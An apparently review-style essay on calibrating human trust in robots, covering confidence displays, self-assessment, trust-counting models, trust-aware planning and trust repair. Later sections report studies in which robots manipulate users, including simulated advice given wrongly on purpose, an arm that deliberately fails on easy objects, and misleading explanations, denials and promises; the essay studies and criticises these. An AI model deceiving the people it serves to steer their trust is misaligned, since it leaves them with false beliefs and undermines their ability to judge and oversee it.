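| Human-like behaviour | Gestures that people already understand | The vehicle starts towards a road, then visibly gives up on it |
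| User interaction | A way for the user to help | The supervisor tells the vehicle where the pursuer is |
| Self-assessment | The machine's estimate of its own abilities | The vehicle reports high confidence in its route planning |
| Information visualisation | Processed data that is easy to take in | A panel shows how sensor errors could affect the mission |
| User assessment | Raw data for the user to interpret | The speedometer reads high but the vehicle isn't moving, so it is probably stuck |

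This order helps designers plan, because they have to choose a readable decision process early but can add a speedometer late. Israelsen and Ahmed also expect the added-on kinds to be weaker, because those depend more on how users interpret them. The classes are very broad, though, and include value alignment, which makes the vehicle behave better and so changes how trustworthy it is as well as how trustworthy it seems.

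Israelsen and Ahmed argue that designers should try to correct users' behaviour rather than their trust. They cite an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which feedback about a system's performance tended to raise people's reported trust, but their behaviour did not match it.

This is a good reason to judge a signal by its effect on reliance. But beliefs still matter in situations that the designer didn't foresee. A driver who watches the road only because an alarm sounds may stop watching if the alarm fails, while a driver who understands the car's limits at least has a reason to continue. (The driver in the San Antonio crash understood them and looked away anyway, so understanding isn't always enough.)

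### Confidence displays

A confidence display shows an estimate of how likely the robot is to succeed at its current job. The display is well calibrated if the robot succeeds at 80 percent of the jobs for which the display shows 80 percent, and likewise for every other percentage.

A badly calibrated display of a robot's chance of success can be worse than no display. Suppose half of a robot's jobs are easy and half are hard, and it succeeds at 95 percent of the easy ones and 55 percent of the hard ones. Its user would succeed at 80 percent of either kind but can't tell them apart in advance. Without a display, the user knows only that the robot succeeds at 75 percent of jobs overall, so they do every job by hand. With a display, the user leaves a job to the robot whenever the displayed chance is above 80 percent. The table shows the results over 100 jobs, ignoring the user's effort.

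| Display | Shown for easy jobs | Shown for hard jobs | Jobs left to the robot | Jobs done correctly | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | None | 80 | – |
| Accurate | 95% | 55% | The easy half | 87.5 | 0.148 |
| Always the average | 75% | 75% | None | 80 | 0.188 |
| Overconfident | 95% | 90% | All | 75 | 0.209 |

The overconfident display is exactly right about the easy jobs, but it leads to five fewer successes than having no display. The losses come from the hard jobs, where the user would have done better alone. The display that always shows the average is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, so it doesn't help the user.

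The Brier score, a standard measure of probability forecasts, detects both faults. It is the average squared gap between the displayed probability and the result, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0, so a lower score is better.

It is difficult to get an accurate estimate from a modern robot of how likely it is to succeed. Many now run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) tested four of these models in simulation. Each model assigns a probability to each part of its next movement, such as turning the wrist or closing the gripper. Zollo and Zemel averaged these probabilities and checked how well the average predicted whether the robot would complete the task.

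Calibration improved sharply until about halfway through a task, then levelled off or got worse. The confidence score measures only confidence in the next movement, so it can stay high after the task has become impossible. For example, an arm that has broken a glass may still have an obvious next move.

Zollo and Zemel also found a partial fix, which was to reword each instruction in 20 ways and average the model's confidence across the versions. This cut calibration error by up to about 40 percent for one model. They also sketched a rule for stopping the robot when it is close to an object and its confidence is unusually low for that stage of the task. In one simulated run, the rule could have stopped an arm before it knocked over a wine bottle. In another, confidence dropped below the cutoff during a grasp that succeeded.

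Other researchers train a separate detector to predict failure. *SAFE* (2025) describes one that uses a model's internal features to give a single score for how likely a task is to fail, even if the task was not in the detector's training data. *ActProbe* (2026) uses only two signals, one based on how consistent the robot's actions are over time and the other on their size.

Detectors that read a model's internal features become less accurate with clutter, different lighting, new objects or reworded instructions, according to *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026). Users are most likely to need a warning in unfamiliar conditions like these.

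Navasardyan and colleagues studied a different method, in which a second AI model judges from a recording whether the robot succeeded. They tested 13 models on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources. The best model had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On assembly tasks, where success can depend on whether two parts are touching, no model scored above 0.60. Newer or larger models may do better, but asking the models to reason for longer did not fix their errors.

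A judge that scores 0.77 could still give an operator mostly false alarms. Suppose it is 77% accurate on both successes and failures, and the robot it watches fails in 10 of 100 attempts. It would catch about eight failures but also flag about 21 successes, so nearly three-quarters of its alarms would be false. Parasuraman and Riley blamed false alarms for much of the disuse of automation. In practice, the models tended to label attempts as successes when the evidence was unclear. This reduces false alarms, but users would see some failed jobs reported as successes.

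### Self-assessment before a task

A robot can also estimate its chances before it starts. The best-developed method is factorised machine self-confidence, which breaks the estimate into five questions.

- Does the robot's model of the world fit this situation?
- How good or bad are the likely outcomes?
- How close to the best possible plan can its planning software get?
- Has it interpreted the user's instructions correctly?
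- How well has it done on past missions?

The third question matters because planning software often relies on approximations, and *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (2018) asks whether these suit the mission. The robot calculates its own answers, so experts don't have to set a confidence level in advance for every situation it might meet, as *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (2022) explains.

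The method is incomplete. In 2019, Israelsen and Ahmed reported that researchers had worked out numerical measures for only the second and third questions. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2024) still listed how to validate a self-assessment as one of the questions researchers had to answer before the method could be useful.

*Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) tested the second question with 155 people online. Participants guided a simulated robot across a grid and could switch between driving it by hand and letting it drive itself. Hitting a crater ended the task, and debris could push the robot off course when it was driving itself.

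Before each task, the robot's software ran 100 simulated trips. A trip earned 100 points for reaching the goal, lost 100 for falling into a crater and lost 1 for each move. The software compared the totals of the positive and negative scores and converted the result to a scale from −1 to 1. The user saw only a label, which rated confidence in reaching the goal from "very bad" to "very good".

A label like this can hide a serious risk. Suppose 80 trips reach the goal and score 70 points each, while 20 end in a crater and score −110 each. The positive total is about 2.5 times the size of the negative one, which gives a score of about 0.85 by the published formula. The user would see "very good", although the robot destroys itself one time in five. (That formula can't produce a score below zero here, yet some of the calculated reports were "bad" or "very bad", so the experiment presumably used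 a slightly different version.)

Significantly fewer tasks ended in a crater when people saw calculated reports than when they saw no reports. But people also abandoned more tasks, so the number of successes did not rise by as much as the drop in crater failures. Giving up was sometimes reasonable, because people lost three bonus points for it, the same as for making 30 moves by hand. The reports raised trust ratings slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant.

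People did more of the driving themselves when the report's label was "bad" or "very bad". But some participants' robots chose labels at random, and Conlon and colleagues found that people tended to follow the reports whether or not they were accurate. In terms of the loop, the signal reached users and changed their behaviour, so the outcome depended on whether the signal was right.

Even the calculated reports may have been wrong for some participants. The simulations used the robot's normal driving policy, but some robots made random moves about half the time. If the simulations ignored this, those robots' reports would have been too optimistic. The same could happen to a physical robot with a worn motor if its self-assessment assumes the motor is working properly.

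A report made before a task can also go out of date. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) used events during the task to trigger new assessments, so that people could adjust how much the robot did on its own.

### Asking for help

A machine can ask for help based on its self-assessment, so the user doesn't have to interpret a number. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence for this, but from software that classified images rather than from a robot.

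Participants worked through 50 pictures of things like ships and horses with each of two classifiers. Both were right 80 percent of the time, but they estimated their confidence differently. One used the probability it gave to its chosen label, which is often high even when the label is wrong. The other used a second neural network, trained to predict whether the label was correct. For each picture, the classifier signaled whether it needed help, and the participant had five seconds to decide whether to step in.

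The researchers ran two rounds with eight people each. Trust in the classifier with trained self-assessment was about 34 percent higher in the first round and about 52 percent higher in the second. Reliance also changed in the first round.

| Average per session of 50 images | Ordinary confidence | Trained self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Person stepped in when the classifier was right | 9.4 | 4.1 |
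| Person left a wrong label alone | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Team accuracy | 90% | 95% |

Part of the rise in trust was justified, because a machine that asks for help at the right moments is more trustworthy than an equally accurate one that doesn't. But participants also rated the classifier with trained self-assessment as the better performer, although both classifiers gave the wrong label equally often. If participants were judging how accurate the labels were, some of the extra trust was over-trust.

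The sample was small, and all 16 participants were engineers or scientists at the laboratory that ran the study and had previous experience of AI. After every picture, they saw the classifier's label and confidence, along with a team score that fell when they relied on the classifier wrongly. A warehouse worker would rarely get such quick and complete feedback. Still, the differences were large and appeared in both rounds, so the result is worth testing with physical robots and ordinary users.

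In the first round, the classifier asked for help when its confidence fell below a threshold, which started at 50 percent and dropped by five points each time the person ignored a request. This rule is also worrying, because a person who was already relying on the classifier too much would get fewer requests. The designers wanted to avoid requests that people wouldn't answer, but in a safety-critical job, an ignored request may be a reason to ask again more forcefully.

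### Warnings based on the user's choices

The signals described so far depend on the machine's chances of success. Okamura and Yamada's warning also depends on what the user does. In their pothole-inspection experiment, the program warned participants when they chose automatic inspection although manual inspection would be more accurate, but only if they had done the same at one or both of the previous two checkpoints. The program tested only for over-trust.

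An on-screen indicator always showed how reliable the automatic inspection was. One group had only this indicator, and four others also got some kind of warning. Participants who got the written warning read that their choice "might not be a good idea". The table covers the six checkpoints before the storm and six during it.

| Warning | People | Inspected by hand, good weather | Inspected by hand, bad weather | Correct in bad weather |
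|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red warning sign | 18 | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 22 | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Written message | 29 | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 19 | 20% | 37% | 62% |

The group without warnings barely changed its behaviour, even though the indicator showed the drone's reliability falling and participants could see and hear the storm. In bad weather, only the group with the written message did significantly more by hand than the group without warnings. Accuracy did not differ statistically significantly between the five groups, but the written-message group was significantly better than the group without warnings at telling roads with potholes from those without.

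Okamura and Yamada suggest that the written message worked best because it mentioned the user's choice, while the others only signalled caution. That is plausible, but people may have done what the message implied without changing their opinion of the drone. Someone who thinks the aim should be to change behaviour would still count this as success. Whether people's opinion changed would matter if the warnings stopped, but the experiment didn't test what they did afterwards.

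The program ignored the user's time and effort, so some of the choices that triggered warnings may have been sensible. Participants had 510 seconds to inspect 22 checkpoints. The researchers estimated that a manual inspection took 15 seconds, an automatic one 10, and flying to the next checkpoint another 10. Inspecting everything manually would have taken 550 seconds, so participants had to inspect at least eight checkpoints automatically to finish in time.

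The study excluded 78 of the 194 people who started because they flew off the route and inspected too few checkpoints. If some warnings distracted people more than others, these exclusions could have affected the comparison between groups.

Outside a simulator, the method also requires a good estimate of whether the person or the robot is more likely to succeed. If designers had such an estimate, they could sometimes have the robot hand over the job without waiting for the user to make a mistake. A warning makes more sense when the user may know something the robot doesn't.

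### Whether explanations help

Robots can also explain themselves, and Sanneman and Shah recommend that these explanations cover a robot's purpose, process and performance. Their factory robot, for example, might tell a worker what it can't sense, that it follows a fixed schedule, and how often it puts items in the right place. They stress that explanations should match trust to the robot's capabilities, not simply raise it. They add that a robot can be good at its job but bad at explaining where it might fail, so users also need to know how reliable the explanations are.

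In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues tested whether giving people a reason would persuade them to follow a robot in a simulated office. The robot first led each participant to a meeting room by a roundabout route. An emergency then began, and a crowd ran one way while the robot pointed the other.

| What the robot's message contained | Share who followed it |
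|---|---|
| No message | 12% |
| An invitation to follow | 22% |
| The same, "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| The same, because it was an emergency robot | 32% |
| The same, because it knew the closest exit | 44% |

The last two messages had a significant effect compared with no message. The reason "because I am a robot" gives people no new information. Nayyar and colleagues included it because, in a well-known study by Langer and colleagues, people were more willing to grant a request that came with an empty reason. Its effect in the robot experiment was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that an empty reason works. The group with no message came from an earlier experiment, so comparisons with it are less reliable than those between the other groups.

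The most persuasive message was misleading, because it offered a closer exit when the two exits were equally far away. People couldn't check this, and they had just watched the robot take a bad route. The message got more people to follow the robot without making it a better guide, which is different from calibrating their trust.

Explanations didn't make evacuations faster either. In a second experiment, a longer message about the robot's camera and its knowledge of the exits persuaded no more people than a short one, and it added about 7.5 seconds to the evacuation. In a fire, that delay could outweigh anything a person learned from the message.

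### When more information makes things worse

Transparency, meaning openness about what a robot is doing and how well, sometimes improves reliance, though many designers assume it always does. Okamura and Yamada cite earlier work by McGuirl and Sarter in which continually updated confidence information improved trust calibration and team performance. They also suggest that people in their own experiment might have learned to use the reliability indicator with more time.

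But each extra signal takes attention. Warmsley and colleagues, citing Kunze and colleagues among others, write that continually monitoring such information can increase workload. An operator studying a confidence gauge may miss what the robot is doing, or stop looking at the gauge.

Israelsen and Ahmed add that too much detail can defeat the purpose of delegating, because someone who hands a task to a robot to avoid complicated reasoning gains little if they then have to follow the robot's. They think the user mostly needs to know whether the robot can do the task as intended. They also warn that people pick up signals nobody designed. For example, old tyres may make a robot look unsafe, and that impression could outweigh an accurate report that its route planning is sound.

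A robot could reduce the load on its user by showing information only when the user needs it. To do that, the robot has to estimate how much the user trusts it at that moment.

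## Robots that estimate their user's trust and act on it

The simplest way for a robot to estimate its user's trust is to count the successes and failures the user has seen. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, developed a model of this kind. In a simplified version, the robot keeps a number *a* for good experiences and a number *b* for bad ones, and estimates that

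trust = *a* / (*a* + *b*).

Each success adds 1 to *a*, and each failure adds a weight *w* to *b*. If *w* is above 1, a failure counts for more than a success. The starting values represent what the user thought before seeing the robot work. Starting with *a* = *b* = 2 or *a* = *b* = 20 gives a trust of 0.50, but trust is much harder to shift with the larger values.

Suppose *w* is 1.5 and *a* and *b* both start at 2. One success raises trust from 0.50 to 3/5, or 0.60. One failure instead raises *b* to 3.5, and trust drops to 2/5.5, or about 0.36. The robot then needs two successes to get trust back above 0.50.

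Over many jobs, the starting values stop mattering. A robot with success rate *r* adds about *r* to *a* and (1 − *r*)*w* to *b* per job, so trust settles at

*r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)*w*).

| Robot's success rate | Where trust settles if *w* = 1.5 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.40 |
| 70% | 0.61 |
| 80% | 0.73 |
| 90% | 0.86 |
| 99% | 0.985 |

Even a very experienced user would therefore slightly under-trust a robot that works 90 percent of the time. Ignoring effort, someone who succeeds 88 percent of the time by hand should use the robot, but if their trust is 0.86, they would do the job themselves. This assumes that trust is an estimate of the robot's success rate. A user who reports 0.86 may know that the rate is 0.90 but give a lower score because the robot's failures are serious.

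### How well counting works

Guo and Yang tested their model on data from 39 people who had steered four simulated drones while searching the drones' images for threats with the help of an imperfect detector. Participants reported their trust after each of 100 trials. The model learned each person's starting values and weights from their first ten reports, every tenth report after that, and the other 38 people's data. On a scale from 0 to 1, its typical error was 0.072, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models.

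The comparison was a little unfair to OPTIMo, one of the older models. Guo and Yang gave all three models only the detector's record, but OPTIMo also uses how often people intervene, as Rezaei Khavas and colleagues explain. The counting model still needs people to report their trust occasionally, and its error rose to 0.085 when they did so only every 25 trials.

Most people gave failures more weight than successes. But four participants almost always reported very low trust, and the trust of some others fluctuated widely. A robot that estimated trust by counting successes and failures would misjudge these people, and might keep trying to persuade someone who would never trust it.

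The model also assumes that the robot's ability never changes. Suppose a robot succeeds at 70 of its first 100 jobs, an engineer fixes it, and it then succeeds at 99 of the next 100. With the same weight and starting values as before, trust would rise only from 0.61 to 0.78. The model can't discount the old failures, as a user who knew about the repair presumably would.

*TIP* (2023) extends the counting model to teams, so that a person's trust also changes when a teammate reports their own trust in the robot. It assumes that teammates are honest and that a single number can express their trust.

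### Where the ratio of 1.5 comes from

The weight of 1.5 comes from *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, which cites a 2021 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues as confirming that failures reduce trust about 1.5 times as much as successes build it.

This attribution is doubtful. The abstract of the meta-analysis, *Evolving Trust in Robots*, describes which factors affect trust and mentions no such ratio. The simulation paper's table of the results contains only correlations, such as 0.60 between a robot's performance and trust, and these can't show how much one failure affects trust compared with one success. The simulation paper also gives two different sizes for the meta-analysis: 69 studies with 7,769 participants, and 142 studies with 7,458.

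Guo and Yang's data support weighting failures more heavily than successes for most people, but not by a factor of 1.5 in particular. In one of their illustrations, a failure counts 2.5 times as much as a success. At that ratio, trust in the robot that succeeds 90 percent of the time would settle at 0.78, well below its actual success rate.

### Does the order of events matter?

The counting model, like a simple estimate of a success rate, depends only on totals and not on the order of events. This seems to conflict with experiments by Desai and colleagues. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) summarises these as showing that early failures led to dramatically lower trust than later ones.

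The conflict is smaller than it looks, because an early failure lowers trust for more of the run than a late one does. The table shows the model's predictions for ten jobs with one failure, again with *w* = 1.5 and *a* = *b* = 2 at the start.

| | Trust after job 1 | Average over ten jobs | Trust after job 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure on the first job | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Failure on the last job | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

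An experiment that averaged trust over the whole run would find that an early failure did more harm than a later one, even if people were counting exactly as the model assumes. To refute the model, researchers would have to show that an early failure still lowers trust more once people have seen the same totals. Counting would also roughly predict the result of the cat-feeding experiment, in which a bad demonstration had little effect on trust after a week. The model doesn't cover people who stop using a robot after its first failure.

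Chen and colleagues also found that the same outcome changed trust more when it came earlier. This fits the counting model, in which each new event is a smaller share of the total. But their own model uses only the current level of trust, not how long someone has used the robot. It predicts that the higher trust is, the further it falls after a failure.

The two models therefore disagree about experienced users. In the counting model, someone who has seen 18 successes and no failures has a trust of 0.91 and loses only 0.06 after a failure, less than half of what a new user loses. Chen and colleagues' participants watched a robot handle just five objects, so their data can't show what happens after months of use.

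### Planning around trust

A robot that can estimate its user's trust can use the estimate to decide what to do. Researchers often model this decision problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. A Markov decision process is a series of choices in which each action earns a reward and changes the situation, and what happens next depends only on the present situation and the action. It is partially observable if the planner can't observe part of the situation, in this case the user's trust, and has to work with probabilities instead. Software searches for the rule for choosing actions that earns the most reward over the whole task, which may mean giving up some reward now to change the user's trust for later.

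Chen and colleagues used this method for a robot arm that cleared three bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time the arm reached for something, the person could let it continue or move the object themselves.

| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Person steps in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fish can | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | 0 |

The researchers used data from 222 people online to estimate how trust changed after each outcome and how often people stepped in at each level of trust. With these estimates, the robot could plan without asking users about their trust. It moved the bottles first, when people had little reason to stop it, and the glass last. A comparison robot ignored trust and started with the glass, which was worth the most points.

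In an online experiment with 201 people, users of the trust-aware robot stepped in 54 percent less often for the can and 31 percent less often for the glass. In an experiment with a physical arm and 20 people, the reductions were 100 percent and 71 percent. The robot never failed in either experiment, so every intervention was unnecessary. The trust-aware robot therefore reduced under-reliance.

The robot may not have needed a model of trust to do this. A designer could have told it to start with the least fragile objects, and the experiments didn't include a robot that followed such a rule. Average trust didn't differ significantly between the two robots. Including trust in the model only slightly improved the researchers' predictions of when people would step in, even though it gave the model more parameters to fit.

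### When a robot should ask for help

A supervised robot can also use its estimate of the person's trust to decide when to ask for help. Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024), in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, studied a simulated robot that collected items from grocery shelves. The team earned 3 points if the robot succeeded, 1 if it asked the person to do the job, and none if the person interrupted, and lost 4 if the robot failed. The robot succeeded 97 percent of the time when the path was clear and 75 percent when there were obstacles.

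The researchers used the behaviour of 33 people to estimate how often someone would let the robot continue. In the model, trust could only be high or low.

| | High trust | Low trust |
|---|---|---|
| Clear path | 100% | 97% |
| Obstacles | 94% | 43% |

Even when their trust was low, people let the robot attempt the harder jobs an estimated 43 percent of the time, with a standard error of about 15 percentage points. This may have been sensible, because interrupting earned nothing and letting the robot continue was worthwhile if its chance of success was above 4/7, or about 57 percent. Someone who thought the robot had a 60 percent chance of success could reasonably have called that low trust and still relied on it.

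Mangalindan and colleagues also point to a questionnaire in which people rated their trust and reliance from 0 to 10. A straight line fitted to the ratings predicts a reliance of about 3 when trust is zero. But nobody rated their trust below 3, so the line is weak evidence about people with no trust.

These estimates show how a robot can infer trust from an intervention. Suppose it starts with an 82 percent probability that its supervisor's trust is high, which was the study's estimate for the start of a session. The supervisor then interrupts a job with obstacles. People with high trust do this 6 percent of the time and people with low trust 57 percent. By Bayes' rule, the probability that trust is high falls to

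(0.82 × 0.06) / (0.82 × 0.06 + 0.18 × 0.57) ≈ 0.32.

If the supervisor had let the robot continue, the probability would have risen to about 0.91. (The study's robot used a simpler update that treated an interruption as a bad experience, and by that method the probability would fall to about 0.57.)

Under the best policy the researchers found, the robot never asked for help when the path was clear. When there were obstacles, it asked unless the probability of high trust was above about 0.73. Counting only the points from the next job gives nearly the same threshold. If the supervisor lets the robot try, it earns 1.25 points on average, compared with 1 point for asking. Allowing for interruptions, trying earns an average of about 1.18 points at high trust and 0.54 at low trust, so it is better than asking when the probability of high trust is above 0.725. The robot benefited from estimating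 trust, but planning to build trust for later seems to have added very little.

In a second experiment, 18 people worked with this robot and with one that never asked for help. The median score was 84 with the trust-aware robot and 69 with the other. Average trust was also higher with the trust-aware robot, at 50.7 compared with 44.9. The other robot never asked because the researchers had calculated that trying a harder job would earn slightly more on average than asking, 1.02 points compared with 1.

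The researchers suggest that asking for help can increase trust because it makes the robot seem cautious. They estimate that a request on a harder job turns low trust into high trust 13 percent of the time, but the standard error is 17 percentage points, so the effect may not exist. However, the trust-aware robot asked because its supervisor was likely to interrupt, and it attempted equally risky jobs without asking when trust was high. A supervisor who took its requests as warnings about difficult jobs would therefore be partly mistaken.

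### Repairing trust after a failure

A robot can also try to change trust directly, by what it says after a failure. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) compared four kinds of message in an online game about delivering medicine in a hospital. In each of 60 rounds, people either sent a robot or steered it themselves. The robot succeeded 75 percent of the time. The researchers again treated trust as either high or low and estimated it from the choices of 16 people.

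| After the robot's delivery | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, then a denial | 88% | 0% |
| Failure, then a short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Failure, then a long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Failure, then an apology and a promise | 67% | 4% |
| Success | 100% | 21% |

Denial was best at preventing a loss of trust, and a long explanation was the best message for restoring it, though a single successful delivery restored trust about twice as often as the explanation did. These differences are tentative because there were at most about 60 failures per message on average, and fewer if some participants didn't use the robot in every round. Every failure came with a message, so the study can't show that any message worked better than silence.

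In this game, a message that kept trust high also encouraged over-reliance, which makes the results less welcome. A successful robot delivery earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and steering the robot by hand earned 30. Sending a robot that succeeded 75 percent of the time therefore earned 12.5 points on average, so people would have scored more by steering it every time. Sending the robot was the better choice only if its success rate was above about 87 percent.

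Some of the messages were also misleading. The apology included a promise that the mistake wouldn't happen again, and one of the long explanations was that a member of staff had fixed the problem by cleaning the robot's camera. Yet the robots that followed were just as likely to fail. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denials that deceive people or shift blame from a robot that is at fault. The same reasoning applies to promises the robot can't keep.

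Two laboratory experiments found that trust rose after a robot apologised, but neither had a comparison group that received no apology. Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics and Trust Repair*, had 30 students work with a four-legged robot on two building tasks. When the robot failed, it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. In the first task, trust fell from 76.5 to 57.0 on a scale from 0 to 100 after the failure, then rose to 65.6 after the apology, recovering 44 percent of the loss. In the second task, trust recovered 38 percent of the loss.

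The apology mainly improved how people felt about the robot. In the first task, ratings of its warmth ended up higher than before the session, but ratings of its competence recovered only partly, which is reasonable because an apology gives no evidence that the robot will do better next time.

*Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (Jelínek and Fischer, 2023) studied a different kind of failure. A small humanoid robot played a guessing game with people and then turned against them. This significantly reduced their moral trust in the robot, but not their trust in its performance. Trust rose again after the robot apologised and behaved well for a while. The experiment couldn't separate the effects of the apology and the good behaviour, and technical problems left only 14 of the 24 participants in the analysis.

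The right response also depends on what went wrong. *Taxonomy of Trust-Relevant Failures and Mitigation Strategies* (Tolmeijer, Weiss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes a robot that malfunctions from one that works properly but surprises its user. A robot that drives off to recharge in the middle of a conversation may need to explain why, but it doesn't need repair. The paper also reports that timing matters. In an emergency experiment, an apology straight after the failure didn't restore trust, but one just before the person's next decision did.

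### Lowering trust that is too high

Researchers have studied trust repair more than trust dampening, in which a robot tries to lower the user's trust. Jelínek and Fischer had their robot explain its limitations partway through the game, but they don't report a separate test of whether this lowered trust.

Perkins and colleagues tested both a warning and an apology in their simulated search-and-rescue game. After the third round, a robot that had done well every time warned that it wouldn't be able to identify targets accurately in the next round, and the number of people who accepted its findings fell from 23 to 13. A robot that had done badly every time apologised and said it would do better, and the number rose from 10 to 18.

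The messages changed people's behaviour in the intended direction, but neither the good robot nor the bad one had changed, so people moved away from the right decision in each case. These results were preliminary, and people began to ignore the messages after two rounds. That limited the harm, but it also suggests that if a robot gives false warnings, people may soon ignore its true ones.

There is little evidence that repair or dampening lasts. In Naderi and colleagues' experiment, trust had barely changed after a short pause for reflection, but the whole session took no more than two hours. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* cites a 2023 study by Esterwood and Robert in which apologies, denials, explanations and promises all failed to restore trust fully after three violations. None of these experiments followed people for days or weeks, and an employer would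 need to know whether the effects last that long before using the messages at work.

### Is the robot manipulating its user?

People use a robot's behaviour as evidence of what it can do. If the robot chooses its behaviour to produce a particular level of trust, the user is unknowingly relying on misleading evidence. On this view, a robot that manages its users' trust is manipulating them, even if the aim is to help them.

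A robot can end up manipulating its user even if nobody designed it to. In *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, Guo, Shi and Yang (2021) simulated a robot that scanned buildings for threats and advised a person whether to put on protective gear. They compared two assumptions about how people who distrust the robot respond to its advice. If such people ignored the advice, the robot had no reason to mislead them. If they did the opposite, the robot sometimes gave advice it expected to be wrong so that the person would do the right thing.

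Guo and colleagues fixed this by giving the robot an extra reward for gaining trust early on, which only slightly reduced the team's performance. This works in their simulation because trust rises only when the robot's advice turns out to be right, so the extra reward encourages honest advice. A robot that could also gain trust by apologising or blaming somebody else might earn the reward without becoming more honest. The simulation involved no real people, and few people may be as contrary as its second assumption requires.

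Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, observe that people tend to assume a robot's actions are the best way to achieve its goal, and that a robot that accounts for this assumption can exploit it. In their experiment, though, exploiting it made the robot more communicative and the users more involved, so taking advantage of trust doesn't have to hurt anyone.

One reply to the objection is that managing trust is acceptable when it makes the user's beliefs more accurate. People often do this. A tired colleague who asks someone to check their figures is trying to lower that person's trust in their work, and few would call it manipulation. By this standard, the messages in Perkins and colleagues' game were wrong because they made beliefs less accurate. Chen and colleagues' robot did nothing wrong by starting with the bottles, since it could handle the glass.

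The reply holds only if the robot estimates its own ability accurately. A robot that overestimates its ability would treat a sensibly cautious user as trusting it too little. The designer's choice of reward also matters. A robot rewarded for how often people use it could start with easy jobs to win trust that it doesn't deserve for hard ones.

Chen and colleagues also simulated a harder test of the reply. They assumed that the arm would drop the wine glass 90 percent of the time, and let it fail on purpose with any object. The robot reached for the fish can first, to see whether the person would step in. If the person didn't, the robot inferred high trust and deliberately failed to pick up the bottles. The person was then likely to stop it when it reached for the glass.

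The deception was worthwhile because of how the task was scored. Letting the robot try the glass would lose 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 3 = 7.8 points on average, while an intervention lost none. The researchers had cut the value of each bottle to 0.3 points, so failing with all three gave up only 0.9 points. The deception raised the expected score if it made the person at least about 12 percentage points less likely to leave the glass to the robot. At the original value of one point per bottle, it would have needed a reduction of about 38 percentage points.

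Across 10,000 simulated runs, this robot scored −1.36 on average, compared with −1.65 for a robot that tried to maximise trust. Both did badly because the rules made the robot reach for every object. A robot that could move the bottles and the can but leave the glass alone could have scored up to 2.9 points without deceiving anyone.

When the robot fails on purpose, the person correctly concludes that it shouldn't handle the glass, but wrongly concludes that it can't handle bottles. In a kitchen, the person might then go on clearing bottles by hand for months. A single trust score doesn't show this error, because trust in the robot as a whole can fall to a suitable level while the user's beliefs about particular jobs become less accurate. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that one number may be too simple.

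The reply therefore needs a second condition, that the robot influences its user with honest evidence. Chen and colleagues considered having their arm fail deliberately only because it couldn't speak, but a designer could have added a warning light or had the arm stop short of the glass. Either would have lowered the user's trust where it was too high without changing their accurate belief about the bottles.

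Deception could also ruin a robot's later attempts to manage trust. Tolmeijer and colleagues cite an earlier study in which trust damaged by deception never fully recovered, even after attempts to repair it. Someone who learned that their robot had been dropping bottles on purpose would have reason to doubt its successes, its failures and its apologies.

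## Whether a robot is the kind of thing that can be trusted

Many philosophers think that a machine can disappoint people but can't betray them, so people can only rely on it, not trust it. On this view, someone who found out that their robot had been dropping bottles on purpose would be wrong to say that it had betrayed them. If these philosophers are right, much of the research on trust in robots is about reliance instead.

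### The argument from betrayal

The argument goes back to *Trust and Antitrust* (Baier, 1986), which distinguishes trusting people from merely relying on them. Baier argued that to trust people is to rely on their goodwill, and not just on their habits or fears. Immanuel Kant's neighbours, for example, used his regular hours as a clock. Because they relied only on his habits, they might have been disappointed if he had slept in one day, but he wouldn't have let them down.

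Hawley's account of trust replaces goodwill with commitment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes her example of someone who always brings too much lunch to work and a colleague who eats the leftovers. The colleague relies on the extra food but has no complaint if there isn't any. If the two had arranged to eat together, the colleague could reasonably feel betrayed. Hawley thinks it would be inappropriate to feel betrayed by a shelf that gives way and breaks a vase, because a shelf makes no commitments.

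Applied to robots, the argument runs as follows.

1. To trust something is to rely on it in a way that leaves one open to betrayal.
2. Only something with goodwill or commitments can betray anyone.
3. Robots have neither.
4. So people can rely on robots, but it makes no sense to trust them.

*Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) observes that an AI system, unlike a human clinician, has no goodwill towards patients and no motive to act in their interests.

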